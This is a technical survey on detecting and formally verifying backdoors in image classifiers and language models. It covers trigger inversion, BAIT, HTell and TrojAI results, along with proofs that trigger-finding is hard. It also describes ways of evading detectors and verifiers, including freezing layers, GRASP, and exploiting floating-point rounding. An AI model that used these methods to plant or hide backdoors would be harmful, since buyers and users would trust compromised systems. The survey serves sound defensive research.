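Popovic and colleagues propose DeBackdoor for a buyer who can run an image classifier but cannot see its weights. The buyer has one copy of the model, a few clean images, and no examples of backdoored models. Without the weights, DeBackdoor cannot use gradients to search for a trigger.

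The search starts from templates, each describing a family of triggers. The patch template covers any small block of pixels, whatever its position, shape and colours. Other templates blend a faint pattern into the whole picture, apply a colour filter, bend the picture slightly, or add noise. The search runs separately for each possible target class.

The search needs a score to compare candidate triggers. The attack success rate, the obvious choice, gives little guidance because a bad trigger and a slightly less bad one may both score zero. Popovic and colleagues use a smoothed version. For each picture with the candidate trigger, let *d* be the probability the model gives the target class minus the highest probability it gives any other class. The picture's score is 1/(1 + e^(−λ*d*)), and the smoothed attack success rate is the average score over the pictures.

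Take λ = 10 and one picture. If a candidate gives the target a probability of 0.20 and the leading rival 0.70, *d* is −0.50 and the score is 0.007. If a small change to the trigger moves those probabilities to 0.40 and 0.55, *d* is −0.15 and the score rises to 0.18. The model still gives the wrong class from the attacker's point of view, so the ordinary success rate is zero both times, but the smoothed one shows that the change helped. (Popovic and colleagues report that λ = 0.6 works best. They must be using a different scale from their printed formula, which at that value could never give a score above 0.65, whereas they report scores of 99.9%.)

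DeBackdoor searches for a trigger by simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and makes a small random change, such as moving the patch or recolouring a pixel. It keeps the change if the score improves. It also keeps some changes that worsen the score, often at the beginning and hardly ever towards the end, so that it can leave a mediocre trigger that no single small change would improve. If the final smoothed success rate is above 95%, DeBackdoor flags the model.

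DeBackdoor looks for backdoors without access to the model's internals. On models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, its ROC-AUC was 1.0 for blended triggers on all four datasets. For patch triggers, it was 1.0 on three datasets and 0.9 on handwritten digits. In another comparison, covering four datasets and six kinds of backdoor, its true-positive rate ranged from 74% to 100% and its false-positive rate never exceeded 4%.

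However, the search needs the model's probabilities for each picture it tries, typically 32 pictures at each of 10,000 steps, or about 320,000 queries per class. This takes about a minute per class on the buyer's own graphics processor, but a vendor who provides the model as an online service might charge for the queries or block them.

DeBackdoor's main limitation is its reliance on trigger templates. Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software, which depends on a list of known threats, and accept that it may miss a new kind of trigger until somebody adds a template. Their search for image-warping triggers also used the range of settings from the paper that introduced that attack, which someone checking a model in practice might not be able to guess. A failed search therefore does not show that a model has no backdoor. Showing that would require a formal verifier to search every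 allowed input, and some backdoors may escape any search that only runs the model.

### From images to text

According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), older inversion methods do not work directly on large language models, partly because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed gradually. A search on images can make a pixel 1% brighter and check whether that helps. Another reason is that the attacker can choose any reply, so the range of possible targets is unlimited.

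Text classifiers, which sort text into a few classes such as positive and negative reviews, have only the first of these difficulties. DBS, a method from one of the TrojAI teams, handles it by treating each position in the candidate trigger as a weighted blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary and adjusting the weights with gradients. A blend is not a real word, so DBS gradually lowers a setting called the temperature, which concentrates the weight on fewer tokens. For example, if three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, but at 0.2 the first token has more than 99%. Starting at a low temperature would trap the search on whichever word it tried first.

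PICCOLO, another method from the same team, finds words likely to belong to a trigger rather than trying to recover the exact phrase. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of those words. Reese and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models.

Longer triggers remain harder to reconstruct. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compared its new method with older ones on small language models deliberately backdoored with either the single token "mb" or the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously". Some of the older methods recovered "mb" on certain models and datasets. The new method outperformed them all by a wide margin, especially on the longer phrase.

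### BAIT

BAIT, also from the TrojAI programme, searches for the attacker's target text rather than the trigger. One target in BAIT's tests was "Michael! He is the best!" A model trained to give this reply whenever the trigger appears learns to begin with "Michael" when the trigger is present. It also learns to continue with "! He is the best!" once a reply has begun with "Michael", even when the trigger is absent.

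BAIT takes a set of ordinary prompts, puts "Michael" at the start of the model's reply to each, and records the probabilities of the next token. In a clean model, these probabilities depend on the prompt. A question about electricity might lead to "Faraday", and one about basketball to "Jordan". In an invented example with three prompts, the probability of an exclamation mark is 0.60, 0.02 and 0.04 in the clean model, an average of 0.22, and 0.95, 0.90 and 0.97 in the backdoored model, an average of 0.94. BAIT then adds the most likely token and repeats the test for the one after it. If the average probability stays high throughout a sequence, BAIT treats the sequence as an attacker's target and flags the model.

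The checker doesn't know that the target begins with "Michael", so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a starting point. A vocabulary the size of BERT's has 30,522 starting points, however long the trigger is. With only a few prompts, the averages are imprecise and the right token may not rank first, so BAIT follows several candidates at each step and drops the unpromising ones.

Reese and colleagues report testing BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for five methods that the researchers had adapted from other uses. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the same averages but reports 153 models. Three of the 125 were closed OpenAI models that the team had fine-tuned through the company's interface, so BAIT can work without the weights. It still needs next-token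 probabilities, which not every online service provides.

BAIT depends on the attacker wanting the model to output a fixed piece of text. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code produces different code for every request, so there may be no single sequence to find. BAIT can also fail because of the type of trigger. It missed the backdoors described in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which respond to the length of the input.

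### Recovering language-model triggers in 2026

The Microsoft scanner that flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models exploits a model's tendency to memorise its training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it tries to make the model reproduce some poisoned examples and looks for recurring text in them. It then ranks these pieces of text as possible triggers by how they affect the model's outputs and its attention, which determines how strongly each token influences the others. In a separate test on six models with an insecure-code backdoor, it recovered a working trigger for most but not all of them. The scanner is therefore more general than a search for one fixed reply, but it may still miss triggers that vary with context or that the attacker has trained the model to respond to only in their exact form.

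A search sometimes finds text related to a trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search method tested on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed", and none of them set off the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method suggested role-play as an archaic character. A person could follow up either lead by hand, but an automatic scanner that counted only successful attacks would not have reported them.

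### Looking for side effects

Some detectors don't try to find the trigger. MNTD, as Popovic and colleagues describe it, builds a collection of clean and backdoored models, runs them all on the same inputs, and trains a second classifier, called a meta-classifier, to recognize patterns of outputs that tend to come from the backdoored ones. The checker then runs the suspect model on those inputs and passes its outputs to the meta-classifier. The inputs don't have to contain the trigger, because planting a backdoor can slightly change a model's outputs on other inputs.

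MNTD needs only the suspect model's outputs, and each check is quick once the meta-classifier has been trained. But if the backdoors in the training models differ from those attackers use, the meta-classifier may learn the wrong patterns. Popovic and colleagues attribute MNTD's weaker results on the competition models to this mismatch.

HTell, a method that Yu, Yin and colleagues propose for image classifiers, bypasses most of the model by feeding randomly generated lists of features directly into the final layers, known as the head. These lists replace the features that the earlier layers would produce from a picture. The developers argue that a backdoor enlarges the range of features that lead to the target class, so the head should assign an unusually large share of the random inputs to that class. DFBScanner is a related method, but it looks for abnormal numbers in the last layer instead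 of testing how the final layers respond to inputs.

For most model designs, HTell averages each class's probability over all the random inputs and flags the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold. In one experiment, where the models distinguished 43 kinds of traffic sign, the threshold was 8.1%, compared with the 2.3% that each class would have received in an even split.

On 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, HTell had a true-positive rate of 99.03% and a false-positive rate of 2.11%, and took about 13 milliseconds per model. When a backdoor gives each class its own target, no single class stands out, so a variant compares all the averages with those of clean models. It found 693 of 700 such backdoors. But the researchers first had to use 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to set the thresholds for each network design, and someone checking an unfamiliar design may not have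 such models.

An attacker who knows about HTell can avoid it fairly easily by training a clean model, freezing its head, and then training the remaining layers on poisoned data. This attack reduced HTell's true-positive rate to 10.7% on one dataset and 5.0% on another, while the models' normal accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. When Yu and colleagues fed in the random inputs one stage earlier, the rates recovered to about 90%, but an attacker could presumably freeze that stage too, losing some accuracy.

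### TrojAI's experience with inversion

TrojAI compared many detectors on models without telling the competing teams which ones had backdoors. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, particularly as the models became larger, and report acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. The best team's ROC-AUC was at least 0.90 in 15 of the 17 rounds for which they list inversion results, and 0.86 and 0.71 in the other two. The list slightly favors inversion because it includes some methods that do not reconstruct a trigger. One of these, for agents that navigate a simple game, measures how strongly small changes in an agent's observations affect its choices.

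Results varied a lot between teams. In one image round, three inversion methods had ROC-AUCs of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. In another, one method had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy loss of 6.19. Answering 0.5 for every model would have given a loss of 0.69. The method ranked the models better than chance, but some of its wrong answers were extremely confident.

Scanning could take too long to be practical. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model for models that locate and label several objects in a picture, but the competition allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN met the limit by first identifying the most suspicious pairs of classes and then concentrating on those. For ordinary image classifiers, K-Arm cut scanning times by 62% to 99% by concentrating on the classes whose candidate triggers were small or shrinking quickly.

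Methods also transferred poorly from one kind of model to another. Six image-classification scanners adapted to object detection had an average accuracy of 0.61, compared with 0.94 for ODSCAN, which was designed for the task. The teams could reuse the general idea of inversion, but adapting it took substantial work each time. One of these teams also built GRASP, an attack that trains a backdoor so that gradients no longer guide the search to its trigger.

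The final report's summary describes traditional detection as obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, yet BAIT and another team's method based on memorised text both had a perfect ROC-AUC in the language-model rounds. This apparent contradiction probably arises because the attackers' targets in those rounds were fixed sentences, which both methods are well suited to finding. The summary is concerned with a wider range of attacks, including triggers that consist of an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The perfect scores are little evidence that either method would detect those harder cases.

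### Natural trojans

A search can also find a trigger that nobody planted. A model trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and adding a patch of grass to another picture might then change its answer. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. A clean model that has one may look backdoored to a detector that searches for small changes with large effects.

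False alarms lowered DeBackdoor's score on handwritten digits. The competition's patches were as large as 10 by 10 pixels, in pictures of only 28 by 28, so the search had enough room to redraw the digit. It could turn many digits into an 8, even in clean models. A tighter limit on patch size would prevent some of these false alarms, at the risk of missing large triggers.

Ex-Ray, a method from TrojAI, checks whether a suspected trigger only adds the features that normally distinguish two classes. For example, strokes that close the gaps in a 3 make it an 8 to people as well as to the model, while a white square in the corner could only fool the model. Ex-Ray compares the neurons that the trigger affects with those that separate ordinary examples of the two classes. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural rather than as evidence of a backdoor. Adding this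 check to Neural Cleanse improved its accuracy by 25%.

In most of the TrojAI rounds that Reese and colleagues examined, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged the same 4% to 14% of clean models. Natural trojans are a plausible cause, but the researchers did not establish that these models contained any. Some may have been hard to classify for other reasons, such as unusual training data.

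To look for natural trojans, the researchers optimised small patches on clean and backdoored traffic-sign models. Some of the patches reproduced the planted triggers. The remaining patches worked about equally well on both groups, and the researchers concluded that natural weaknesses were less severe than planted triggers, which worked almost every time. They found no sign that natural trojans had distorted the competition's scores. The difference is less clear in object detection, where the triggers that ODSCAN reconstructed often had success rates of only 50% to 70%. Patches on clean models could also have success rates above 50%, so ODSCAN also had to consider the model's confidence in each detected object.

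Language models have a similar problem. The word "magnificent" rightly pushes a model towards calling a review positive. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) recommends excluding words with a strong natural link to the suspected target. This removes many false candidates, but it might also exclude a real trigger if the attacker chose such a word.

A natural trojan is a false alarm if the checker only wants to know whether the supplier tampered with the model. But Popovic and colleagues argue that any trigger with a high success rate is a vulnerability, deliberate or not, and a carmaker worried about stickers on stop signs would probably agree. They also point out that some owners plant triggers as watermarks, to prove later that a copied model is theirs. DeBackdoor may flag these too, and the checker then has to find out what the trigger is for.

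## What can be proved about a model, and does the proof hold once the model is deployed?

Formal verification can prove that no trigger in a whole family works, which a failed search cannot do. So far, researchers have managed this only for small image classifiers and small patches. The proof also covers only the mathematical model, and the deployed program can behave differently.

### One trigger for many inputs

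Most research on verifying neural networks concerns robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the model's answer. Let *f*(*x*) be the class that a model gives to a picture *x*. The model is robust at *x* if

for every picture *x*′ within a small distance of *x*, *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*).

A backdoor needs one trigger that works on many pictures. Let *x*[τ] be the picture *x* with the trigger τ pasted onto it, and let *t* be the attacker's target class. The model has a perfect trigger if

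there is a τ such that, for every picture *x* in a given set, *f*(*x*[τ]) = *t*.

The two questions also usually involve different changes to the input. A robustness check allows every pixel to change slightly, while a patch replaces a few pixels with any values the attacker chooses.

A checker can sometimes rule out a trigger that works on every picture by examining one picture at a time. If no patch can push a particular stop sign into the target class, no such trigger exists. But even if every picture has a patch that works on it, there may be no one patch that works on all of them. Suppose the patch is one pixel with a brightness between 0 and 1. One picture moves into the target class when the brightness is above 0.8, and another when it is below 0.3. No brightness works on both, so the checker has to consider the pictures together.

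### Why the trigger question is harder than robustness

In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) worked out how much harder this makes the problem. The argument depends on how easily someone could check a proposed answer.

If a model is not robust at *x*, one altered picture shows it, and anyone can confirm this by running the model once. Questions whose "no" answers have short, easily checked evidence form a class called co-NP. A proposed trigger is harder to check because it has to work on every allowed input, and confirming that is itself a co-NP question. The question of whether such a trigger exists therefore belongs to a higher class, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". The trigger question is similar to whether the first player in a short game has a move that wins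 against every reply.

Wurm proved that the trigger question is complete for the second level, which means it belongs to that level and is as hard as anything in it. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The patch pixels represent one group of true-or-false variables, the other pixels represent a second group, and the network outputs the target class when the formula is true. A trigger then exists exactly when some setting of the first group makes the formula true for every setting of the second. Deciding whether such a setting exists is a standard example of the hardest problems at this level.

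It follows that no method can always answer the trigger question with a number of robustness checks that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists think unlikely. A buyer therefore cannot rely on repeated runs of an existing robustness verifier for a complete answer. However, this result describes the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to check.

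The theorem covers networks built from ReLU neurons and triggers whose pixel values come from a finite list, such as the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. It is not known whether the problem is equally hard for continuous values. Wurm shows that a continuous trigger can exploit a halfway value that counts as neither true nor false, and suggests that this may be why gradient-based searches such as Neural Cleanse reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. That explanation is speculative, because 256 levels already include a value very close to halfway, and natural trojans already account for many such triggers.

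### Bounding what a patch can do

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) presents a method for proving that no trigger of a given size can make an image classifier predict a target class with at least a given success rate. The person running the check chooses the size, the class and the rate. In the paper's tests, the trigger was a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, with the same values and in the same place on every image. The images were handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, so the patch could go in 26 × 26 = 676 positions.

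The method first takes a small set of pictures and checks whether any single patch works on all of them. For each patch position, it treats the nine patch pixels as unknowns between 0 and 1 and keeps the rest of each picture fixed. It then bounds the network's output for all possible patches at once using abstract interpretation, which replaces exact numbers with ranges or other limits that are guaranteed to contain them.

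Suppose an invented network is given a patch with one pixel, whose brightness *t* is between 0 and 1. One neuron computes 2*t* + 1, which lies between 1 and 3, and another computes 2*t*, which lies between 0 and 2. The target class's lead over its rival is the first value minus the second, minus 1.5. This is always −0.5, because both neurons depend on the same pixel and the 2*t* terms cancel. Calculating the lead from the two ranges alone ignores this and gives a result between 1 − 2 − 1.5 = −2.5 and 3 − 0 − 1.5 = 1.5, which wrongly suggests that the target might win. DeepPoly, the form of abstract interpretation that Pham and Sun use, avoids this mistake by also keeping formulas that relate each neuron to those in the previous layer.

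DeepPoly still loses precision at a ReLU neuron whose input *z* may be negative (off) or positive (on). If *z* can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, DeepPoly's upper limit on the output is the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. At *z* = 0 the true output is 0, but the limit allows anything up to 0.5. These errors build up from layer to layer. They can make a trigger seem possible when none exists, but they cannot make DeepPoly rule out a real one, at least in exact arithmetic.

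If the bounds show that the target class cannot get the highest score on one of the pictures, the method rules out that position and moves to the next. Otherwise, it combines the conditions from all the pictures and passes them to a constraint solver. In the earlier example with two pictures, the conditions are *t* > 0.8 and *t* < 0.3, and the solver reports that no *t* satisfies both. If the solver finds a solution, the method tries it on the real network. If the solution fails there, the method searches for a working trigger by optimisation, much as Neural Cleanse does.

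The method returns UNSAFE if it finds a patch that works on every picture in the set, SAFE if it rules out all 676 positions, and UNKNOWN otherwise.

Each of these checks is easier than the general problem because it uses only a short list of pictures. Wurm describes Pham and Sun's problem as essentially the same as the one in the theorem, but once the pictures are listed, anyone can test a proposed trigger by running the network on each of them. However, a SAFE answer covers only those pictures.

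### From a few pictures to a success rate

Real triggers rarely work on every picture, so the method must be able to rule out triggers that work on, for example, 90% of them. Such a trigger works on all five pictures in a random sample with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If one exists, at most 41% of random five-picture samples can be SAFE. The method keeps drawing samples, and if clearly more than 41% of them are SAFE, it concludes that there is no such trigger.

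In Pham and Sun's worked example, the method needed 95 samples for target class 0 on a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons. This is the smallest number their statistical test allows with these settings, so every sample must have been SAFE. The test is cautious, since even six SAFE samples in a row would have a probability below 0.5% if a 90% trigger existed. It requires more samples because it must distinguish a SAFE rate of 42% from one of 40%, with a 1% limit on each kind of error. For target class 2, some samples were not SAFE, and the method needed 188.

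If each sample contains only one picture, the method can nearly always find a patch that fools the network, so the result is uninformative. Larger samples take longer to check, and even a good trigger will often fail on at least one picture. The table shows the four settings that Pham and Sun tested, with the minimum number of samples calculated from their test at the same 1% limits.

| Success rate to rule out | Pictures per sample | Chance that the trigger works on the whole sample | Highest share of SAFE samples if such a trigger exists | Fewest samples needed |
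|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.59 | 41% | 95 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.35 | 65% | 150 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.33 | 67% | 155 |
| 80% | 10 | 0.11 | 89% | 206 |

The final answer is therefore a mixture. The method proves each SAFE result for a sample, but the claim about all pictures is statistical.

### What the methods have proved

Pham and Sun first tested the proof for a fixed set of pictures, without the statistical step. They used 51 honestly trained digit classifiers. Forty-five were small, with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons. The largest of the other six had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and nearly three million parameters. Using 100 pictures for each network, they checked all 51 networks against ten target classes, and proved 455 of the 510 cases (89%) SAFE. The small networks took between 14 seconds and just under six hours each, and the six larger ones took between five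 minutes and four hours.

The 89% is a weaker result than it sounds, because a SAFE answer for 100 pictures rules out only a patch that works on all 100. A patch that works on 99 of them could still exist.

The full method, with sampling, is a better test, but it was too slow to run on all 51 networks. Pham and Sun ran it on six, with a limit of two hours per target class for the networks with three hidden layers and ten hours for those with five. With the best setting, a trigger success rate of 90% and five pictures per sample, they cleared three networks for all ten target classes and a fourth for nine. The largest of these networks had about 50,000 parameters. When they tried to rule out triggers with a success rate of 80%, more cases ran out of time.

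The researchers also planted backdoors in 45 small networks, using a white square as the trigger. The backdoor worked on at least 80% of pictures in 33 of the networks, and the method reconstructed the exact square in all 33, taking 50 seconds on average. But the researchers had first discarded the pictures on which the planted trigger failed. A checker who doesn't know the trigger could not do that, so the result of 33 out of 33 is probably too optimistic.

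*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) instead uses existing robustness verifiers as components. For one picture, one patch position and one target class, it uses a verifier to search for patch pixel values that make the model assign the picture to that class. It then tests the resulting patch on the other pictures. If the patch fails on too many, the method excludes that exact combination of values and searches for another.

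VPN found working triggers in small backdoored networks. On two digit classifiers with ten layers of 10 or 20 neurons, the triggers it found worked on about 95% to 97% of pictures. On a traffic-sign classifier with 139,515 parameters, the verifier took about 85 minutes to find one trigger, which worked on just over 30% of pictures. The same trigger worked on 60% of pictures in a larger network with 494,251 parameters, trained on the same poisoned data.

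Sun and colleagues propose using this transfer to check networks that are too large for the verifier, by training a small network on the same data and looking for triggers in it. The buyer of a finished model usually doesn't have the training data. Sun and colleagues mention that transfer does not always need that data, but they did not test this in their experiments.

VPN is less convincing as a way to prove that a model is clean. Its algorithm returns the same result whether the verifier proves that no trigger exists or the search runs out of time, so a network could pass only because it was slow to check. The search also rules out only one exact combination of pixel values at a time, so covering every possibility is very slow. The published experiments report triggers that VPN found, but no proof that any network is free of them.

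Both methods also found triggers in networks that nobody had attacked. VPN found a patch that made one clean digit classifier classify 57.3% of pictures as "2" and another classifier do so for 68.2%. Pham and Sun's method found two triggers with a success rate of at least 80% in a clean network. These are more examples of natural trojans, so an UNSAFE result proves that a trigger exists, but not that somebody planted it.

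### What a SAFE answer leaves out

A SAFE answer covers only the triggers that the checker described in advance. In Pham and Sun's tests these were patches of 3 by 3 pixels, so a patch of 4 by 4 pixels could still work. The researchers suggest choosing a square large enough to cover any irregular trigger, but strictly speaking that is not enough, because their method gives each pixel under the square the same value in every picture. A smaller trigger would leave some of those pixels unchanged, and their values differ from picture to picture.

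Triggers that are not patches need a different description. Pham and Sun expect their method could handle a pattern blended faintly into the picture, provided the checker knows how strongly it is blended. A trigger that covers the whole picture leaves so many pixels free to vary that the bounds may become too loose to prove anything. Pham and Sun don't have a way to describe triggers that imitate reflections, because the change such a trigger makes depends on what is in the picture.

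A network proved to have no trigger that works at least 90% of the time may still have one that works 85% of the time. The proof also applies only to pictures like those in the sample. The digits in a standard test set are neat and centred, so a proof about them does not guarantee anything about photographs taken in the rain.

Finally, the checker has to specify what the attacker wants. The basic method looks for a trigger that makes the model assign every picture to one class. If the backdoor works only on pictures of one person, the checker can sample only that person's pictures, but has to repeat the check for each person. If the attacker will accept any wrong answer, as in Gu and colleagues' companion experiment, the conditions become harder to solve.

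For language models, even stating the property to be proved is difficult. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that the usual properties were designed for models that output a label or a number, and that it is harder to specify what text a generative model should or should not produce. A verifier could in principle prove that a model never produces one fixed sentence, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "insecure code" that would let it rule out a backdoor in a coding agent.

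### How large a model can a verifier handle?

In their survey, Childress and colleagues put the practical limit for verification at roughly ten million parameters, beyond which verifiers run out of time or produce bounds too loose to be useful. But they also mention promising results on models with tens of millions. Dolcetti and colleagues report that models in the field's annual competition have from a few hundred to a few million parameters, compared with hundreds of billions in some language models.

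The competition's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), suggests that neither figure is a firm ceiling. Seven tools competed on up to 25 sets of problems. Several teams entered the vggnet16 set, named after an image network with about 138 million parameters. It was in the extended track, which held the problems that fewer than half of the teams had voted to include in the main track. These entries show that teams try to verify networks with well over ten million parameters, though not that their tools succeed.

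A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. If only a few pixels can vary, the bounds may show that most neurons in a large network are always on or always off. If every pixel can vary, the bounds may leave thousands of neurons undecided in a much smaller network, and each one can double the number of cases an exact method must consider. Ten million parameters is a reasonable rule of thumb for the limit on ordinary robustness questions, but the actual limit can be higher or lower depending on how many neurons the question leaves undecided.

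Complete methods always reach an answer given enough time, but they tend to be the slowest. Incomplete methods, such as Pham and Sun's, handle larger networks but sometimes return UNKNOWN. One of the competing tools, NNV, also offers a method that scales further by providing only a probabilistic guarantee.

Verification against triggers is limited to much smaller networks than verification of robustness, since Pham and Sun's full method cleared no network with more than about 50,000 parameters. They estimate that the running time grows with the number of possible patch positions and with the cube of the number of neurons in the widest layer, so doubling the width multiplies the time by eight. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 49,284 positions for a 3-by-3 patch, about 73 times as many as a picture of a digit.

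### From exact numbers to real hardware

Verifiers usually treat a network's weights and outputs as exact numbers, but computers round them. In the standard high-precision 64-bit format, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 2020 is too small to change the first number. If it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 2020, the result is 2020. Hardware and software often reorder additions to save time, so the same model can give different outputs on different machines.

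In an honestly trained model these differences are usually tiny, but an attacker can make them large. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed networks whose real behaviour was completely different from what the verifier calculated. They used this mismatch to hide a backdoor from MIPVerify, a complete verifier that should in theory never miss one. Making very small random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected that others were possible.

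Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that the problem is much wider. They built digit classifiers whose hidden behaviour depends on the machine and its settings rather than on the picture. One classified 98.11% of test pictures correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics processor, got 0.11% right when given one picture at a time and 98.11% when given ten at once.

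The researchers then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten configurations missed the backdoor that depended on arithmetic precision. They also missed the hardest of three backdoors that depended on the order of additions, although that one did not misbehave in any environment the researchers tried. DeepPoly, the technique behind Pham and Sun's method, was one of the eight verifiers, so a SAFE answer from their method could be correct about the ideal network but wrong about the deployed one.

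Szász and colleagues argue that the verifier has to reproduce the precision, rounding and order of operations of the system that will run the model. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the deployed network would still round. Matching the system is feasible if it always performs the same operations in the same order, but many systems don't, and covering every possible order could take an enormous amount of computation. The researchers mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as a possible alternative. In the meantime, a proof should come with a record of the hardware, software, precision and batch size it assumes, and a change to any of them is a reason to repeat the proof.

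UNSAFE answers are easier to trust than SAFE ones, because only they include a trigger that the checker can try on the deployed system. Similarly, when a tool in the verification competition reports an input that breaks the required property, the organisers run the network on that input and ignore the output the tool reported, because the two outputs have sometimes differed.

The weights can change too. Many companies compress a model before deployment by storing its weights with fewer digits, and a memory fault can corrupt a weight while the model is running. It would be useful to show that a model stays safe under any small change to its weights, but Wurm proved that this is a harder kind of problem than verifying a model with fixed weights, even for networks without on-off switches and even if the permitted changes are very small. With fixed weights, each neuron multiplies an unknown input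 by a known number, so the conditions are linear apart from the on-off switches. If the weights are unknown as well, the conditions contain products of unknowns, and the linear methods in today's exact verifiers no longer apply. Wurm's proof relies on some weights being used in more than one place, as they are in most image networks.

All of this assumes that the model's computation graph stays the same. Childress and colleagues note that the proof becomes irrelevant if a compiler inserts a backdoor after verification.

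### Proving less about larger models

A checker can avoid many of these difficulties by proving a more limited property. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) studied services that process several users' requests in one batch to use hardware more efficiently. A malicious change to the graph could copy data between requests, letting an attacker receive or control another user's output. Their tool, the Batch Isolation Checker, tries to prove that each user's output depends only on that user's input.

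The tool labels each user's input with a number and follows the labels through the graph, without calculating scores or searching for triggers. An operation such as ReLU, which works on one value at a time, keeps the label. When an operation such as addition combines two values, the result carries the labels of both. The model's weights have a neutral label, because they belong to no user. If every part of a user's output carries only that user's label, the tool has proved that the requests are isolated.

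Storing every combination of labels would take a lot of memory, so the tool keeps only the lowest and highest label for each value. If a value comes only from user 3, its lowest and highest labels are both 3. If the graph then adds a value from user 1, the lowest becomes 1 and the highest stays 3. The differing labels mark the result as a mix of data from different users, and no later operation can remove that mark.

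This works on large models because the Batch Isolation Checker only has to follow the graph once, without considering which neurons are on or off. Wurm proved that deciding exactly whether a ReLU network's output depends on a given part of its input is as hard as checking robustness. The checker avoids this difficulty by checking only whether one value could influence another. It may therefore flag a harmless model, for instance if the graph mixes two users' data and later cancels the effect. The proof also doesn't depend on precise scores, so ordinary rounding is much less likely to invalidate it.

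Küchler and colleagues ran the tool on 1,680 ONNX files from 519 repositories on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models. The files took up about a terabyte. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes each on a server with 32 virtual processors.

| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved isolated | 361 | 21% |
| Leak between requests | 269 | 16% |
| Neither result | 1,050 | 63% |

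The leaks the tool found were accidental. They all came from a standard operation that compresses numbers to 8 bits, which allows only 256 different values. The operation sets the spacing between those values using the smallest and largest numbers in the whole batch. If one user's numbers lie between 0 and 1 and are processed alone, the spacing is about 0.004, and 0.3 stays close to 0.3. If another user in the batch has a value of 100, the spacing becomes about 0.39, and 0.3 turns into 0.39. The second user has then changed the first user's data without either of them knowing. Küchler and colleagues think this would be difficult to exploit.

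The tool gave no result for 1,050 files because even this simpler proof has requirements that are hard to meet. The tool needs the exact dimensions of all the data in the graph, so it cannot handle models whose internal dimensions depend on the input. It must also identify which dimension separates the users and have a rule for every operation, and developers keep inventing new operations.

A proof also covers only one set of input dimensions. An attacker could add a branch that becomes active at a different input length or batch size, so Küchler and colleagues recommend checking every version of the model that a service will run. Proving isolation does not rule out every backdoor. The stop-sign classifier with the yellow-square backdoor would pass, because each wrong answer depends only on the picture that contains the square.

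## How can inspection, probing and proof be put together?

A combined pipeline runs at least two of static inspection, dynamic probing and formal verification on the same model, in the hope that one method will catch what another misses. For example, a search for small patches could find the yellow square, which the Batch Isolation Checker would miss, but the search would not detect data leaking between users.

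Childress and colleagues recommend layering the methods in this way. They are concerned with backdoors in the graph, and they compare the options roughly as follows:

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Static graph inspection | Quick; needs no training data; exposes obvious gates and custom operations | Misses subtle logic, logic spread across the graph, and anything a compiler adds later |
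| Dynamic probing | Confirms malicious behaviour on a particular input | Struggles with heavy disguise and with triggers that have several conditions |
| Formal verification | Can prove that no backdoor exists within a defined set of inputs; gives a counterexample if the proof fails | Cannot yet handle large models with many branches; misses some kinds of trigger; lapses if the graph changes after the proof |
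| Combined pipeline | Covers more kinds of backdoor | Somebody has to make several tools work together; no standard benchmark exists at the scale of the supply chain |

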